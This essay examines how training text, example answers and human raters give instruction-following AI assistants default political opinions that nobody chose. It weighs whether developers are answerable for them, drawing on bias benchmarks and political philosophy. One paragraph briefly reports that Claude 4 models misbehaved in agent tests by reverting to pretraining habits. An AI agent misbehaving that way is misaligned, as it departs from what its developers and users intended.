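# Values nobody chose: how training text and human raters shape the default opinions of instruction-following AI

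## How a model trained to follow instructions comes to have opinions

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic train these programs further to follow instructions, and offer the results to the public as the assistants ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Suppose a user who states no view asks such an assistant for a short briefing on rent control, the legal limits that some governments set on rents. The briefing opens with tenants whom rising rents have pushed out of their neighbourhoods, describes limits as a form of protection, and mentions the effect on new building in one sentence near the end. Every statement in it may be true, but the briefing still favours rent control, which the user did not ask it to do.

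A short text about rent control could as easily lean one way as the other. According to *A dynamical system model of gentrification* (2024), economists have long documented the drawbacks of rent control, while other researchers have found that some versions reduce displacement. The paper describes the balance between the two as "far from being settled". Anyone who writes a short text on such a subject has to decide what to put first and what to leave out, and few arrangements would seem neutral to both sides.

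A model's default opinion is the view or slant its output shows when the user has not asked for one. Here "opinion" describes only the text and leaves open whether the program believes anything. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) measured such defaults on a large scale. It combined 212 political issues with thousands of writing requests from real chatbot conversations, and sorted the answers by whether they favoured the issue, opposed it or stayed neutral. The eight models tested, all from late 2024, were seven open models that anyone can download and one commercial product, GPT-4o-mini. Each model gave one kind of answer at least half the time on 70% or more of the issues. Often that answer was neutral, but GPT-4o-mini consistently took a side on 111 of the 212. Some of those issues, like domestic violence, are ones where hardly anyone would want neutrality. Others divide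 the American public, such as gender-inclusive language, which the model favoured.

Newer commercial models differ more from one another. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) gave six of them writing tasks on 107 policy proposals before the 2026 Swedish election. OpenAI's model wrote mostly balanced text on 77 of the proposals, while Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, wrote mostly one-sided support for 50. The wording of the prompts partly explains that support, since even the "neutral" prompts could ask for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro. It less easily explains the differences between models, because all six received the same prompts. On whether health and school staff should have to report undocumented migrants, Grok scored 1.2 on a scale from −2 (against) to +2 (for), and the other five averaged about zero. A language model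 did the scoring, and the planned check by human coders was still unfinished.

*Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026) reports a test of 20 models on questions about economic cause and effect where supporters of government intervention and supporters of free markets expect opposite answers. Seventeen models were more accurate when the established answer was the one interventionists expect, and the models' mistakes also leaned towards the interventionist answer. This is some reason to think a model's briefing on rent control would lean in favour of it more often than against it, although predicting an effect and writing a briefing are different tasks.

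### From a text predictor to an assistant

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer gathers a very large body of text (the pretraining corpus), much of it from the internet. An algorithm then adjusts the model's numerical parameters so that the model gives a higher probability to the word that actually comes next. The penalty at each step is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that word, and the total penalty is smallest when the model's predictions match the frequencies in the corpus. If seven in ten passages with a certain opening about rent control went on to criticise it, an ideally trained model would continue that opening with criticism about seven times in ten. The developer chooses which sources to include and which text to filter out, but can do so without considering rent control, so the model can acquire this tendency without anyone choosing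 a view.

Pretraining produces a base model, which does not yet behave like an assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) shows the difference with a single prompt, the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base model Llama 3.1 405B named George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order, a treaty on plant varieties and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant built on that base model, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped. The slant of a base model's output depends heavily on the text it is given, so it can favor landlords when continuing a landlords' newsletter and tenants when continuing a tenants' leaflet. An assistant answers in a more consistent voice, which takes shape in post-training, all the training that follows pretraining.

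Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning. The developer collects example instructions with good answers and continues training the model to predict the next word on this material. The people who write the answers set a pattern for what a briefing looks like, how much it hedges and which considerations it includes. Few of the examples will concern housing, but the pattern can still carry over to subjects the examples don't cover.

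Many qualities of a good answer are easier to recognise than to describe, so preference training has people compare answers to the same instruction and mark the better one. In the usual version, which Lambert explains, the developer uses these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to give any answer a single quality score. The assistant then generates many answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the assistant's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI established this approach in 2022 with InstructGPT, using raters it hired. Some later methods train the assistant directly on the comparisons, without a reward model. The whole family of methods is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

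The people who rate the answers can introduce their own values at this stage, even if nobody asks them to. For example, a rater comparing two briefings on rent control might prefer the one about displaced tenants because it seems more humane. The reward model then learns to give slightly higher scores to whatever set that briefing apart, including in answers on other subjects.

Some of the values that raters pass on to a model are the developer's. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, observes that raters sometimes extend the designers' own preferences to cases the designers have no time to judge. Someone chose those values. In other cases nobody has settled the matter beforehand, and *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that RLHF determines only implicitly whose preferences count. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*,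 doubt that raters' answers are always preferences, since people often make up responses on the spot to questions they have never considered. If they are right, training can give a model a value that not even its raters held. When Ghafouri and colleagues left out the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts.

A newer kind of post-training replaces human judgment with an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a math problem is correct. Developers use a growing share of their computing power for it. But a briefing on rent control has no single correct answer to check against, so the pretraining corpus, the example answers and the raters are still the likelier sources of any slant in such texts.

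When post-training does not cover a situation, a model can revert to habits from pretraining. Anthropic, on its Alignment Science Blog, gave this as the main reason its Claude 4 models misbehaved in certain tests of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with software tools. The vast majority of the data meant to make the models helpful, honest and harmless was ordinary chat without such tools, and in the tests the models fell back on what the company calls the "pretraining prior". That case concerned conduct rather than political opinion, but no developer can write examples for every contested subject, and rent control may well be among those left out.

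### Intent alignment and value alignment

Researchers use the word "alignment" for the effort to make AI systems behave as people want, but they have meant at least two things by it. The narrower meaning comes from the AI researcher Paul Christiano's *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), which defines an AI as aligned with a person, H, if it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". Christiano later called this intent alignment, for example in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021). The definition covers what the system is trying to do, not how well it succeeds. An assistant who buys apples for an employer, believing the employer likes them, is aligned even if the employer prefers oranges. Christiano treated working out which action is right as a separate problem, because he thought the broader questions were less urgent and likely to need different techniques. Preference training developed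 with a similar aim. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes the task as creating agents that behave "in accordance with the user's intentions".

Value alignment aims to build AI that acts on good values of its own, beyond following instructions. *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2025) lists it after alignment with instructions, intentions and preferences, as the level at which a system has to tell right from wrong. According to *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026), developers could try to build artificial moral agents that make such judgments themselves, or people could work out the values and then teach or encode them. Anthropic's approach combines elements of both. The company wrote a "constitution" that sets out Claude's ethos, as Axios reported in *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026). Anthropic uses it in the hope that the model will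 reason about values and not merely obey fixed rules.

Critics of value alignment start from the fact that somebody still has to say which values count as good. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) points out that calling the problem "normative" gives no method for choosing among values. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) objects that talk of universal human values obscures which values a system is supposed to capture, and that the usual framing of the problem helps developers escape accountability. *The Value of Gen-AI Conversations* (2025) warns that a value the developer overlooks may drop out of the process altogether. Together, these complaints support a charge of developer imposition, which is that an AI company subjects users to its values without their consent. A few employees decide what a good answer looks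 like, and millions of people receive answers of that kind. Experiments from 2023 and 2026, cited by Bruinsma and colleagues, found that opinionated writing assistants shifted their users' attitudes, sometimes without the users noticing.

Training AI to follow instructions can answer the charge that developers impose their values on users, but only to the extent that the AI obeys the user. *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* (2024) recommends this approach for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, because it avoids the hard problem of specifying human values precisely. The essay is about safety, but the same reasoning applies to imposition. If the assistant does what the user wants, it acts on the user's values, and the developer has supplied a tool, as the maker of a word processor does. A later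 essay, *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, calls instruction-following the main target that developers already pursue in practice. It also warns, perhaps unintentionally, that the AI might obey the developer instead. It describes a hypothetical developer who promises that its AI will be safe because "it will do what we tell it to", where "we" means the company.

### Values without a decision

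Even a model that obeyed its user perfectly could lean toward one side, because instructions leave some choices open. In the rent-control case, the assistant carried out the user's instruction, and its lean showed in what the instruction left unspecified. In the Swedish tests, the commercial models mostly did as they were told. They argued for a proposal when instructed to in 83 to 93% of cases on average, and against one in 97 to 99%. The same models differed in what they wrote when given no direction.

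Christiano's definition allows for this, since it says an aligned AI can make errors, "including moral or psychological errors". A system could be trying its best to help and still treat one side's framing as simply good writing. It might instead ask the user which perspective to take, but Christiano expects an aligned system to weigh such questions against the annoyance of being asked, and few people would tolerate a list of questions before every briefing. It is also unclear what the system would be trying to match, since a user who has never thought about rent control may not want any particular slant. Christiano regarded "what H wants" as the shakiest part of the definition.

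A value skew is a default opinion that resembles the views of some demographic, national or political groups more than others. It is an unchosen value if no one at the developer decided that the model should have it. It is easiest to believe that a default arose without a decision when the stakes are low. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) used pineapple on pizza as a control topic, and most of the commercial assistants were mildly or strongly in favour. In *MillStone*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) made models choose between two positions on contested questions, and the models sided unanimously with golf as a sport. It seems unlikely that a developer decided either point. The same models agreed, every time, that AI is beneficial for society. People who work at AI companies might well hold that view, and the answer alone does not show whether anyone chose it for the models.

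The Washington Post asked six leading models political questions, and The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that 80% of the answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 contained only left-leaning arguments. Even models with a conservative reputation leaned left, which a company advertising a conservative model is unlikely to have chosen. In Jewish World Review's version of the Post article, *AI politically biased*, Anthropic said that it trains Claude to treat political viewpoints equally and objected that the test does not reflect how most people use its products. The lean is not always unintended, however. Chatbots have historically leaned liberal, "and sometimes deliberately so", according to Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*

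Many of a model's opinions are neither fully deliberate nor fully accidental. The models that Röttger and colleagues tested wrote overwhelmingly in favour of legal same-sex marriage. This may be because developers trained them to "encourage fairness and kindness", a phrase from OpenAI's published guidelines, and that principle led them to support same-sex marriage, but Röttger and colleagues could not rule out other causes. If this explanation is right, OpenAI chose a principle that nearly everyone accepts, and its models took a position on a disputed law as a result. Whether OpenAI also chose that position depends partly on how much foresight one expects of a developer.

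Who is answerable for such values is a moral and political question about what a company owes its users for effects it did not intend, and no measurement of a model can settle it alone. Whether training for obedience removes these values is an empirical question, which researchers can test by comparing a model's defaults before and after the training. Lambert thinks post-training mostly draws out what the base model already contains, which gives some reason to expect inherited leanings to survive, though Lambert rejects the stronger claim that post-training changes little besides style. Answering one question does not answer the other. If a developer tried hard to remove a skew and failed, it would be odd to conclude from that alone that the developer had imposed it. Another developer may have shipped a model with a known skew that a week's work would have removed.

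## The case that values nobody chose are not imposed

To impose values on users, a company must do something to them, and it is hard to say what an AI company does to anyone when its model favors views nobody chose. A defender of the companies needs only one of three arguments to work: that nobody intended the values, that they belong to the society that wrote the training text, or that users can get rid of them by asking.

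### The argument from intention

People usually call something an imposition when someone has done it to them on purpose. A defender can build an argument on that:

1. A company imposes a value on its users only if somebody at the company intends them to receive it.
2. Nobody at the company intended users to receive an unchosen value.
3. So the company does not impose unchosen values on its users.

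This argument is a reconstruction that uses ideas from twentieth-century writers on political freedom who had governments and employers in mind. The first premise needs defending, while the second follows more or less from the definition of an unchosen value.

The most useful source for this case is *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), in which the economist and political philosopher Friedrich Hayek holds that one person coerces another by threatening harm with "the intention thereby to bring about certain conduct". Someone who has borrowed the library book you wanted gets in your way but does not coerce you. If a person harms you without trying to make you serve their ends, Hayek thinks the effect on your freedom is no different from that of a flood that destroys your house. He also worries that a looser definition would make coercion unavoidable, because people who live together constantly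 affect one another's options. The same worry applies to texts. Almost any short briefing on rent control slightly favors one side, and if doing so unintentionally counted as imposing values, every school textbook writer would be imposing values on pupils.

But Hayek's definition also requires a threat, and an assistant that writes a slanted briefing threatens nobody, even if its company slanted the briefing on purpose. (Murray Rothbard, in a chapter available as Mises Daily's *F.A. Hayek and the Concept of Coercion*, wanted an even narrower definition, limited to physical violence and the threat of it.) A defender who adopted Hayek's whole definition would have to excuse deliberate propaganda, which few people who worry about AI companies would accept. It is better to treat imposition as milder than coercion and keep only Hayek's requirement of intention.

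The philosopher Isaiah Berlin (1958), in *Two Concepts of Liberty*, also ties coercion to purpose. Coercion implies "the deliberate interference of other human beings", so nobody is unfree merely because they cannot jump ten feet in the air. But Berlin then considers a person who is too poor to buy bread, though no law forbids it. That person may feel oppressed if they believe that other people's arrangements, made "with or without the intention of doing so", keep them poor. By this wider test an unchosen value might count as imposed, because people arranged the training that produced it. A defender can reply that Berlin is writing about frustrated wishes. A user who had no view on rent control and got a slightly slanted briefing has had no wish frustrated, unless they wanted a balanced one.

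US Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), applies a similar test to the AI models that federal agencies may buy. Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in the outputs, unless the user prompted those judgments or has ready access to them. A lean that came from the training text by accident would seem to pass. But this is weak evidence that the drafters shared Hayek's view. The same clause requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools", whatever anyone intended, and the order instructs officials to allow for technical limitations, so the drafters may have just doubted that developers could remove every lean.

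The guidance that followed depends less on intention. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) lets agencies ask a vendor for the results of its bias tests, such as tests that use paired prompts on political topics. Such tests can detect a political lean whether or not anyone intended it. Agencies can also end the contract of a vendor that refuses to correct a violation. By May 2026, the Department of Energy (2026) had issued its own guidance on putting the order's principles into contracts.

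The argument excuses a company only if nobody chose the skew in its model, and people disagree about how common such skews are. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called the political slant of AI "100% intentional", as The American Bazaar reported, and blamed "squads" of employees who write policies and encode them in the systems. His example was Google's image generator, which had drawn a Black George Washington. That may show that Google overrode its model in one area, but it is poor evidence that every lean in every company's text is intentional. A more general reason for doubt is that developers now publish long documents on the character their models should have, and according to Lawfare the companies' own employees write most of them. A defender of the argument can concede that the values in those documents were chosen and still claim that nobody chose the rest.

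Even so, a lack of intention may be little comfort if the influence is large. In *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, an episode of Conversations with Tyler recorded in October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive said that if the whole world talks to one model, it might subtly convince people of something: "No intention, it just does." Altman found this scarier than criminals misusing AI or an AI seizing power deliberately. The host, the economist Tyler Cowen, answered that people are hard to persuade. Cowen may be too confident, given the experiments in which slanted writing assistants shifted their users' attitudes. A defender of the argument from intention can more safely reply that an influence can be harmful, and worth a great deal of effort to prevent, without anyone having imposed it. That reply makes the argument quite hard to refute, but it also makes the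 conclusion less reassuring, because a company that didn't impose its values could still have been careless.

### The argument that models mirror society

The argument from intention fails once a company notices a skew and decides to keep it. Another argument would still apply, because it depends on whose values they are. It has three premises: a model's skew reproduces opinions in the text it learned from; society at large, not the developer, wrote that text; and someone who passes on other people's opinions unaltered is not imposing their own. If all three are true, a user who dislikes the skew has a complaint against society rather than the developer.

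Developers and officials have put forward the first premise. When it released its Llama 4 models, Meta said in *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) that all leading models had historically leaned left on debated political and social topics, and it attributed this to "the types of training data available on the internet". A former official who worked on the Biden administration's AI initiatives made a broader claim in The American Bazaar's report, that models reflect "all the contradictions and biases in human language". Neither concluded that developers impose nothing, and Meta promised to remove the lean. The full argument is a reconstruction that starts from their explanation.

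Pretraining gives the explanation some support, since it fits a model's predictions to the corpus. So does the size of the corpus, since nobody could read all of it, let alone check its politics. In Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, Meta puts the training data for one Llama 4 model at about 40 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

It is harder to believe that the corpus represents society. Axios' *Meta's move on AI bias raises risk, eyebrows* (2025) describes the usual material as most of the internet that is not behind a paywall, much of it in American English. Such a collection overrepresents people who write a lot in public and leaves out people who write nothing. Meta's remark about a left lean points to the same problem. If models lean left of the public, either the text they learned from does too, or something later in training added the lean. Either way, the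 defender can claim at most that models reflect the people who wrote the text, not the society that uses them.

Developers also choose what goes into the corpus. Meta told the Stanford researchers that it mixed public data with licensed data and information from its own products, and it scored zero on the question that asked for its five largest public sources. Outsiders therefore cannot check how closely the mixture resembles anyone's opinions. In post-training, Meta also used its own models to sort the example answers and removed more than half of them as too easy. That probably had nothing to do with politics, but the mirror argument holds only if all of this selection leaves the balance of opinion roughly as it was, and nobody has shown that it does.

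Meta's announcement also suggests an objection that would hold even if the corpus were a perfect sample of society. In Meta's own tests on contentious topics, Llama 4 gave answers with a strong political lean half as often as Llama 3.3, an earlier model. If a developer can and does halve that rate between releases, it partly controls how much political lean reaches users, and so has some responsibility for what its models say.

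The defender's best reply is that editing out a model's inherited lean would be the real imposition. Meta wants a model that "doesn't favor some views over others", but somebody at Meta has to decide which views deserve equal treatment and what counts as favouring one. At least no small group of employees chose the lean that a model inherits from millions of writers. A public library faces a similar choice when most of the books published on a subject take one side. It can buy what publishers offer or correct the balance according to its librarians' judgment, and many readers would trust the first policy more.

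This is a serious point against careless correction, but it assumes that a developer could leave the inherited opinions alone. The models people use have all gone through post-training, which adds the choices of example writers and raters. This includes Llama 3.3, so the lean that Meta set out to reduce came from a model it had already post-trained. The argument would apply much better to a base model trained on unfiltered text, but very few people use one.

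### The argument that users can override a default

A user who dislikes the rent-control briefing can ask for another one written from a landlord's point of view. If the assistant complies, it is hard to see what the company has forced on anyone. The argument assumes that a default imposes a value only on people who cannot easily get something else, and that an obedient model provides something else as soon as the user says what they want. If so, an obedient model's defaults impose nothing, just as a word processor's standard font imposes nothing. Unlike the other two arguments, this one does not depend on where the default came from, so it would also excuse a slant that the company chose deliberately.

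Altman held a version of this view in 2023. In an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, from which New Atlas published extracts, he said that no two people would ever agree that a single model was unbiased on every topic, and that the answer was to give users "more personalized control". The executive order is partly consistent with this view, since it exempts judgments that the user prompted. It also exempts judgments to which users have ready access, but a vendor can meet that condition by disclosing the model's standing instructions, even if users cannot change them.

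The argument is strongest for a model that obeys completely. *Machines of Faithful Obedience* (2025), a personal essay about the risks of advanced AI by Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, describes systems whose only goal would be "maximum obedience to our instructions". They would follow the intent of an instruction as well as its words. Barak does not discuss imposed values, so applying the idea to them is again a reconstruction. Following intent matters here because a user who asks for "something fairer to landlords" should not have to specify every sentence that needs to change.

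Current models are trained to do more than obey. *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* lists roughly four things that developers train them to do: predict text, follow instructions, refuse harmful requests and solve hard problems. Only one of these is obedience, and refusals depend on the developer's idea of harm. Barak would also keep such limits, and is willing in *Thoughts on Claude's Constitution* to tell AI systems which values and rules to follow. But the limits may rarely matter on ordinary political topics. The commercial models in the Swedish election tests mostly argued for or against a proposal as instructed. These results support the argument but don't settle it, because writing one-sided text on request is easier than removing a slant from text meant to be neutral.

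A harder objection is that users have to notice a default before they can override it. The person who asked for the briefing had no opinion on rent control and may not know that the briefing could have opened with the effect on new building. Berlin describes the denial of freedom as blocking every door but one. Here the other doors are open in theory, but they aren't much use to someone who doesn't know about them.

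The defender can reply that nobody needs to spot each slant separately. A user can write one standing instruction, such as "always give the best case for both sides", that applies to every later request. Newspaper readers do something similar when they assume their paper has a slant and occasionally buy a second one. This is a good answer for users who already suspect a slant. But the people most exposed to an unchosen value take the assistant's briefing for a plain account of the facts, so they have no reason to write the instruction.

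Users might still go to another company. Hayek thought that a seller who sets unwelcome terms does not coerce buyers as long as they can do without the product or get it elsewhere. He made an exception for a monopolist who controls something people cannot live without, like the owner of the only spring in an oasis. AI assistants are far from essential, and several companies sell them. But competition protects users from a slant only if the products differ in slant. In the Washington Post's test, even the models with a conservative reputation leaned left, so a user who switched companies to escape that lean might have found much the same one.

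## The case that developers answer for values they did not choose

A critic can argue that an AI company can be responsible for a value it never chose, much as a restaurant is responsible for food that makes its customers ill. Even if nobody at the company wanted a rent-control briefing to favour tenants, the company chose the training text and the raters, and it decided when to release the model. It could have measured the lean before release, with much better access than the outside researchers who now do so.

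### Responsibility for what a company leaves undone

In *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum called a system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favour of others, whether or not its designers intended it to. Preexisting bias, in their terms, comes from society and can enter a system despite the designers' good intentions. Technical bias comes from the limits of the machinery. For example, a booking screen may have room for only a few flights, so travellers overlook the rest. Emergent bias appears in use, when the users or their circumstances differ from those the designers had in mind. A bias that a model picks up from its training text would be preexisting, and a model trained mostly on American text might show emergent bias in Sweden.

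This shows that bias can exist without intention, but a flaw can be real without being anyone's fault. In *Constraints on Freedom* (1983), the political philosopher David Miller offers a way to decide whose fault it is. He imagines someone shut in a room and asks when that person is unfree to leave, rather than merely unable to. The answer depends on whether another person, Y, is morally responsible for the shut door. The right-hand column below extends Miller's cases to AI.

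| What happens to the door | Miller's verdict | A comparable case in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Y shuts it to confine the person inside | Unfree | A manager secretly orders a slant |
| Y shuts it without checking whether anyone is inside | Unfree | A company releases a model without testing its political defaults |
| The wind shuts it, and Y, whose job is to check the rooms at seven, is away on a private errand | Unfree | The training text produces a lean, and the team responsible for finding such leans skips the test |
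| The wind shuts it, and a passer-by who knows about Y's duties ignores a call for help at half past six | Unable, but not unfree | An outside researcher notices a lean and leaves it to the company |
| Y checks the room but misses someone hiding in a cupboard | Unable, but not unfree | A company tests carefully and misses a lean that appears only in unusual requests |
| The wind shuts it, with nobody assigned to check and nobody nearby | Unable, but not unfree | A lean arises before anyone knows how to measure one |

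Miller's conclusions about freedom don't apply directly to a slanted briefing, because it doesn't lock anyone in, but Miller's test of who has to answer for an outcome is still useful. Miller distinguishes being responsible from being to blame, since a responsible person owes a justification and may have a good one.

The comparison with Miller's story is weakest on the question of duty, because Y has an assigned job and it is less clear who gave AI companies the job of checking for political leans. Some companies have taken it on themselves, as Meta did when it promised to remove the lean from Llama. Vendors to the US government may have to show an agency their bias tests. For everyone else, the duty has to rest on a general idea of what sellers owe their customers, which leaves open how many subjects to test and in how many languages. A company that tested 200 issues and missed the 201st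 looks a lot like Y missing the person in the cupboard.

Other philosophers would drop the question of duty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* contrasts Miller with Felix Oppenheim and Matthew Kramer, for whom it is enough that a person caused the obstacle. On their accounts, Y makes the person in the cupboard unfree despite the careful search. By the same reasoning, a developer would answer even for leanings that no reasonable test could find. Miller objected that chains of causes go back too far. Suppose someone throws away an apple seed, and it grows into a tree that sets off a rockfall, which traps a stranger in a cave. It seems absurd to hold the apple-eater responsible, though Kramer accepts that the stranger is unfree. A purely causal test would also hold everyone whose forum posts ended up in the training corpus responsible for a language model's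 leanings. Miller's test is harder to apply, but it at least distinguishes those people from the company.

Once a developer has seen the test results, it foresees that users will receive the lean, though it may still not want them to. The argument from intention relies on ordinary usage, which is inconsistent about what counts as intentional. In an experiment published in 2003, the philosopher Joshua Knobe told people about a company chairman who hears that a new programme will raise profits and harm the environment, doesn't care about the environment, and goes ahead. Asked whether the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, 82% said yes. When the programme would help the environment instead, only 23% said he helped it intentionally. Philosophers still dispute why the answers differ. But if people readily call a foreseen harm intentional, a company that knowingly shipped a lean can't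 use ordinary usage as an excuse.

Hindriks (2016), in *Freedom Under an Indifferent Dictator*, gives a moral reason for treating restrictions due to indifference like intentional ones. Berlin had observed that intentional restrictions are disrespectful because they show ill will. Hindriks argues that restrictions due to indifference are disrespectful too, and so would count any constraint for which someone is morally responsible as a limit on freedom. By this reasoning, a company disrespects landlords if it learns that its model shortchanges them and doesn't care enough to look into it.

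A company might also leave a skew alone for reasons other than indifference. It might fear that a correction would introduce a worse slant, or it might need its engineers to fix a more dangerous fault. In Miller's terms, these reasons are justifications. A company that offers one has accepted that it must answer for the skew, which the argument from intention does not require.

### Whose judgment the raters carry

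Much of a model's character comes from people who don't work at the company, or who work for it only by the hour. If those raters happened to prefer the briefing about displaced tenants, the company might reasonably attribute that preference to them, depending on what it hired them to do. The philosopher Steve Coyne distinguishes three roles.

On the extension model, raters answer as they think the designers would, and a designer who disagrees with a rating can overrule it. Coyne's main example is InstructGPT, whose researchers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences". They also wrote the raters' instructions, answered questions about hard cases in a shared chat room, and used 75% agreement with their own judgments as a soft cut-off when hiring raters.

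On the evidence model, raters tell designers something the designers don't know, such as whether a claim is true or what a community finds offensive. Coyne places Anthropic's early work in this category. Its researchers mostly let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, hoping that a varied crowd would judge well.

The authority model treats raters like a small legislature. Their verdict counts because they are a random or representative sample of the public and because the company has agreed to be bound by their decision. Agreement among raters matters much less than it does in the extension model, because a representative group should disagree about as much as the public does.

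These roles have different consequences for responsibility. Coyne thinks it stays with the developer under extension. If a company hires only people who share its outlook, and they favour the tenants' briefing, the resulting lean is close to being the company's own, even if nobody there ever thought about rent control. Evidence and authority spread the responsibility to some degree, because they give the company a reason not to interfere. Coyne recommends authority for political controversies, such as whether a model should state who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer. Coyne thinks who won is a factual question, but that the public should have a say in whether a model refuses to answer it.

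A company might also claim to defer to the public while keeping control. Coyne calls this "responsibility laundering", adapting a term for hiding one's own agency behind a technology. For example, a company might advertise a diverse panel and then remove members who disagree with its staff. The panel would then represent only the company, but the company would still look less responsible than it is.

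Using even an honest panel only partly addresses the objection that developers impose their values on users. On Coyne's account, the company probably has to consent to the panel's authority, but users don't have to. A Swedish user might receive the majority view of a representative American panel instead of the developer's values, which may well be an improvement, but the user didn't agree to either.

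The make-up of the rater pool is therefore a decision with foreseeable effects. González Barman, Lohse and de Regt, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?*, argue that it affects accuracy as well as fairness, because people in different social positions notice different mistakes. They give the example of primatology, where researchers overlooked female primates' active role in social hierarchies until more women entered the field. They also argue that balanced output doesn't require each rater to be balanced. A pool of people with clear views may do better, provided that the company recruits from opposing sides.

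The company also decides how much to leave to raters before they start work. *The Empty Signifier Problem* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the decision about which qualities the ratings should cover from the decision about whether to define those qualities or let raters interpret them. The paper gives examples of both approaches. OpenAI gave ChatGPT's reviewers detailed guidelines on political bias and controversial subjects, including worked examples of hard cases. An Anthropic project asked people to find harmful outputs and deliberately left "harmful" undefined. A lean that followed from OpenAI's guidelines would be hard to call unchosen. Anthropic chose to leave the meaning of "harmful" to participants, even though it did not choose the definitions they used.

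Raters can have a lot of latitude. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, call this alignment discretion and compare it with the discretion of judges. They take a pair of answers and a list of principles, and work out which answer, if either, follows each principle better. If every principle that separates the answers favors the same one, there is a consensus and the rater has nothing to decide. If the principles conflict, the rater has to rank them. For instance, "be helpful" might favor "Take an aspirin", while "refer to experts" favors "See a doctor". If no principle separates the answers, the choice is entirely the rater's.

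Buyl and colleagues applied this to human ratings in two public safety datasets, Anthropic's and PKU-SafeRLHF. They took 21 principles from a project that drew on public input and had GPT-4o judge which answer followed each one better. The principles conflicted in 15 to 20% of pairs. Where the principles reached a consensus and the raters expressed a preference, the raters went against the consensus in 28.9% of pairs in Anthropic's dataset and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF. Two small open reward models trained on the ratings did so in about 22% and 13% of pairs.

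Buyl and colleagues call such ratings arbitrary, which seems too harsh. The raters had never seen these 21 principles, so some may have followed a sensible principle that wasn't on the list, and GPT-4o may have misjudged other cases. The results also come from public datasets, and companies may supervise raters more closely for their commercial products. Still, a developer who published the 21 principles as a description of what these raters taught the model would have been wrong about a fair number of cases.

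Both sides can use this result. A defender can say that a value formed by thousands of small judgments from strangers is about as far from a company's decision as a value can get. A critic can answer that the company gave raters this latitude and could have checked how they used it. Buyl and colleagues point out that courts build precedent slowly, case by case, which leaves room for review and correction. A rater's choice has no comparable safeguard, and that choice can affect millions of conversations once the model is in use.

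### Defaults that nobody can avoid

A company that tried to remove every bias would still have to put something first in the briefing. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made this point about defaults in general in *Nudge* (2008). Their example is the director of a school cafeteria who finds that children take more of whatever food comes first. The director might arrange the food for the children's health, for profit or at random, but something has to come first. The director also can't just give the children what they would have chosen anyway, because what they choose depends on the arrangement.

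Jillian Fisher and colleagues apply similar reasoning to language models in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025). They argue that training data, algorithms and the way people use a model are all obstacles to true neutrality, and that people disagree about what neutrality would be. But they also argue that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and they suggest ways for developers to approximate it.

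A default can unavoidably influence people without imposing its maker's values on them. Somebody has to decide which side of the road people drive on, and few drivers feel that the decision subjects them to another person's values. Whether a default is an imposition depends partly on whether its maker had a reason that the people affected could accept, and partly on whether they can do otherwise if they want to. Someone who asked an AI for a briefing can request a different one, even though drivers can't choose their side of the road.

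However, the fact that the director must put some food first doesn't excuse putting the cake there, and a company that must have some default on rent control doesn't have to keep the one it found. This also weakens the defence that a company merely passes on what society wrote. If every version of the briefing involves an arrangement, the company can't claim that it did nothing by keeping the inherited one. By the same reasoning, the critic can't reasonably demand a model with no slant, only that the company look at the default and be able to defend it.

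### Power without an author

Both sides have so far looked for someone to hold responsible. There may be no such person, but the influence could still be large enough to worry about.

The political theorist Iris Marion Young developed an idea of this sort in *Responsibility for Justice* (2011). Her central example is Sandy, a single mother who has to leave her flat because a property developer is converting the building. Sandy looks for somewhere within reach of her job, finds little she can afford, and can't pay the deposit on the one suitable place. Nobody has cheated her, and the landlords and agents have followed the accepted rules. Young calls the result a structural injustice. Many people, through their ordinary actions, together put a whole class of people at risk of losing their homes without intending to.

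A model's values can become skewed without anyone planning it. People post their opinions, companies collect the posts, and raters pick the answers they like. Some of the writers, including state media, do intend to persuade, but they don't control how their text affects a model. Millions of people could then receive briefings that lean in the same direction.

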